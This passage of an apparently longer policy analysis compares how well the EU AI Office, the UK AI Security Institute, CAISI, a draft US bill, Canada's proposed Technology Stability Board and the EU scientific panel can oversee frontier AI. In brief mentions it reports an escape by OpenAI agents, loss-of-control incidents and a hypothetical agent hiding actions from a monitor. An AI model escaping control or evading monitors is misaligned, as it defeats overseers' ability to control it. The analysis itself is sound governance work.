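Developers have the best access and the most skill, and they see results first. Critics usually object that regulators then depend on what companies choose to tell them. According to Uuk, the open letter complaining about developers' self-declarations came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups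 asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

Two cases from 2026 support them. OpenAI did not submit the required report on its agents' escape in May, and Anthropic's public risk report left out the company's uncertainty about how fast AI was speeding up its research. In both cases, officials or the public knew less than the company did, though neither case shows that a company lied.

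The threat of fines or a ban, which EU officials cite in reply, deters a company only if someone is likely to catch it breaking the rules. The Code helps a little, because signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, and it can refuse access if the model counts as at least as safe as one the company has already assessed.

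OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Rivals would have the skill and some incentive to question each other's tests. However, US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither advantage, and its members would share an interest in light rules.

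### Permanent government staff

The AI Act gives the AI Office the strongest powers of the existing government bodies. Its main weakness is a shortage of staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. A year later, the office had 38 safety staff and 145 people in all.

The drafters expected only 5 to 15 developers to have the Act's systemic-risk duties, which would give the office about three to eight safety staff per developer. But they warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the same staff will have to deal with many models that are no longer especially advanced.

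The drafters also found that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the newest developments, because staff always had urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit. The office may have improved since then, as Uuk reports that in November 2026 it presented a survey of new capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Advisory Forum. Members of the EU panel could also do this work. They wouldn't have the daily deadlines, but they would have much less time.

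The UK AI Security Institute has the opposite strengths. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and tries to break their safeguards. According to the drafters, it has recruited leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by sending headhunters to California, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. But they noted that it had no regulation to enforce, so it needs developers' agreement to see unreleased models. A developer that stopped cooperating would face embarrassment but no fine from the institute.

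The legal position of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is less clear. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* warned that without a clear framework in law, the government and developers may be unsure how to handle advanced systems.

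The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A president can introduce such requirements much faster than Congress can, but a successor can drop them just as quickly.

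Legal authority would not be enough without staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal to require CAISI evaluations before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released it if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could run two six-week evaluations at a time, it would complete about 17 a year. With five developers each releasing six models a year, 13 of the 30 would reach the public without a finished evaluation.

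### US government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would combine an embedded evaluator's access with a regulator's power. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

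Two rival bills in Congress would leave the testing to independent organisations. Under the July version of one bill, a new Commerce Department official would license these organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology raised a good argument for using government staff instead. Because there are only about five leading developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry that would have to be built from nothing.

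The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and the draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself", and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but the bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

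The bill would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it were signed in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, after the EU panel's first term had ended.

The evaluators would be independent of developers but not of the administration. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so its secretary might hesitate to block a model that was ahead of Chinese competitors. European officials would learn about a danger only if the US government or the developer told them.

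### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) describes its purpose as regulating AI, but Canada has not publicly settled how the board would do so. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, and which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them. If the new board worked the same way, it would get its evidence from bodies such as the AI Office and CAISI and leave enforcement to them.

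A board of this kind could still find dangers that its members miss, because no country learns of every incident. If three regulators each knew of one case in which an AI agent had hidden its actions from a monitor, each might treat its case as isolated, but a board that received all three reports could warn everyone.

The board does not exist yet. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international organisation with his G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. On 3 December he was still saying countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board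 is urgent*).

Getting the most important countries to join will be difficult. In September Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States was rejecting regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to lead on global guardrails, but needs the support of the US and China. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement since the American midterm elections, and the civil-society groups behind the open letter want it to support Canada's board.

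Members would also have to agree on which risks to cover. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports that Carney mentioned dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity as well as biological hazards. That list is much broader than the Code's four mandatory risks. Members will probably agree more easily on biological weapons than on democracy.

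### The five tests side by side

| | Access | Skill | Speed | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything | Very high | See results first | None | Full control of their own models |
| AI Office | Whatever the Commission can justify demanding | Good, but few people | Weeks or months | From developers, not from politics | Mitigations, fines and withdrawal |
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to | Very high | Can test before release | From developers, though it needs their goodwill | None over developers |
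| CAISI | Voluntary reviews | Limited by staff numbers | Can test before release | From developers, not from the administration | Unclear in law |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators (draft) | Inside companies | Depends on hiring | Continuous, after an 18-month wait | From developers, not from the administration | Secretary could block a release |
| Technology Stability Board (proposed) | Undecided, probably through national regulators | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on its member governments | Undecided |
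| EU panel | Documents through the Commission, for up to three members | Broad, but thin on each subject | No published opinion in its first six months | Strong from developers, weaker from the Commission | Can only warn and advise |

The UN panel has more independence from any single regulator than the EU panel does, but no way to obtain a developer's documents.

### The case for putting a panel in the lead

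Kai Zenner argued in 2025 that Europe's strategy for advanced AI depended on the scientific panel. People who want a panel to lead usually mean it should decide which dangers to look for and judge the evidence, while others run most of the tests. On this view, independence is more important for a panel than having its own laboratory.

Panel members don't profit when a model goes on sale, and they have less reason than officials to defend the current rules. Henna Virkkunen has called the EU's rules adequate, so an official, unlike a professor on the panel, would have to contradict a superior to report a danger the rules don't cover. Critics such as ICCL reply that many academics have ties to AI companies, and the Commission controls members' pay and reappointment.

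A panel can also cover more subjects than a small regulator. The AI Office may have only a few specialists on each subject, while the panel's 60 members work on subjects ranging from weapons to manipulation. A developer understands its own models best, but it may not know that a competitor's agents fail in the same way as its own, which a panel with documents from both could notice. The panel's breadth helps less once a task begins, because usually only three members work on each task.

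Supporters also expect people to trust scientists from many countries more than they trust a company or a single government. Maria Ressa wanted rival governments to be able to use the UN panel's report, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a finding by American government evaluators that an American model was safe or a Chinese one unsafe. But public trust is the least tested part of the case, and scientists do not win it automatically. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, for example, called the UN panel opaque.

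### The case against

Several people have argued for full-time experts with more access or power. Few were writing about the EU panel, but their arguments apply to it.

The drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted more permanent staff, and a comparison of working days supports them. The AI Office's 38 safety staff supply 8,360 working days a year if each works 220. The panel's 60 members would each have to work 139 days a year, on top of another job, to match that. At 20 days each, they would provide as much work as five or six full-time officials. Zenner's answer was to appoint younger researchers who would do the work themselves, but they too have other employers. The panel's supporters can also reply that judging evidence takes less time than producing it, and that the Commission could not hire many of these scientists full-time at any realistic salary.

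The panel has no laboratory either. Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three American bills, and stresses that government staff would do the testing. People who run a test notice details that a written report leaves out, such as a model hesitating when it finds a real company's name in a practice network, so a panel that only reads reports may ask for the wrong follow-up test. Mandated experts can run the test, but the panel then has to wait for their findings and has no clear right to see them.

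Access is a harder problem. Apollo Research's case for placing evaluators inside companies also counts against the EU panel, which can only ask for documents. Its members could gain a little more access through their university jobs by applying for the free access that the Code promises to independent evaluators. They could then test a released model with few safeguards and use their published findings in the panel's work. But the developer would set the selection criteria for people who may later warn the regulator about it, and the Commission would have to decide whether this created a conflict of interest. The arrangement would also reveal nothing about the company's unreleased models.

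The panel cannot make decisions, so if it took the lead, it could identify a danger correctly and still change nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want the government to set and enforce the standards, and Brando Benifei, a negotiator of the AI Act, wants the AI Office to use the powers it already has. They see little use in another expert opinion unless someone acts on it.

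Bengio's fear that recommendations would politicise the UN panel's work suggests a good reason not to give the panel the power to punish companies. Scientists who could fine a company would soon have to defend their findings against the company's lawyers, and might become more cautious about reporting a danger they could not yet prove.
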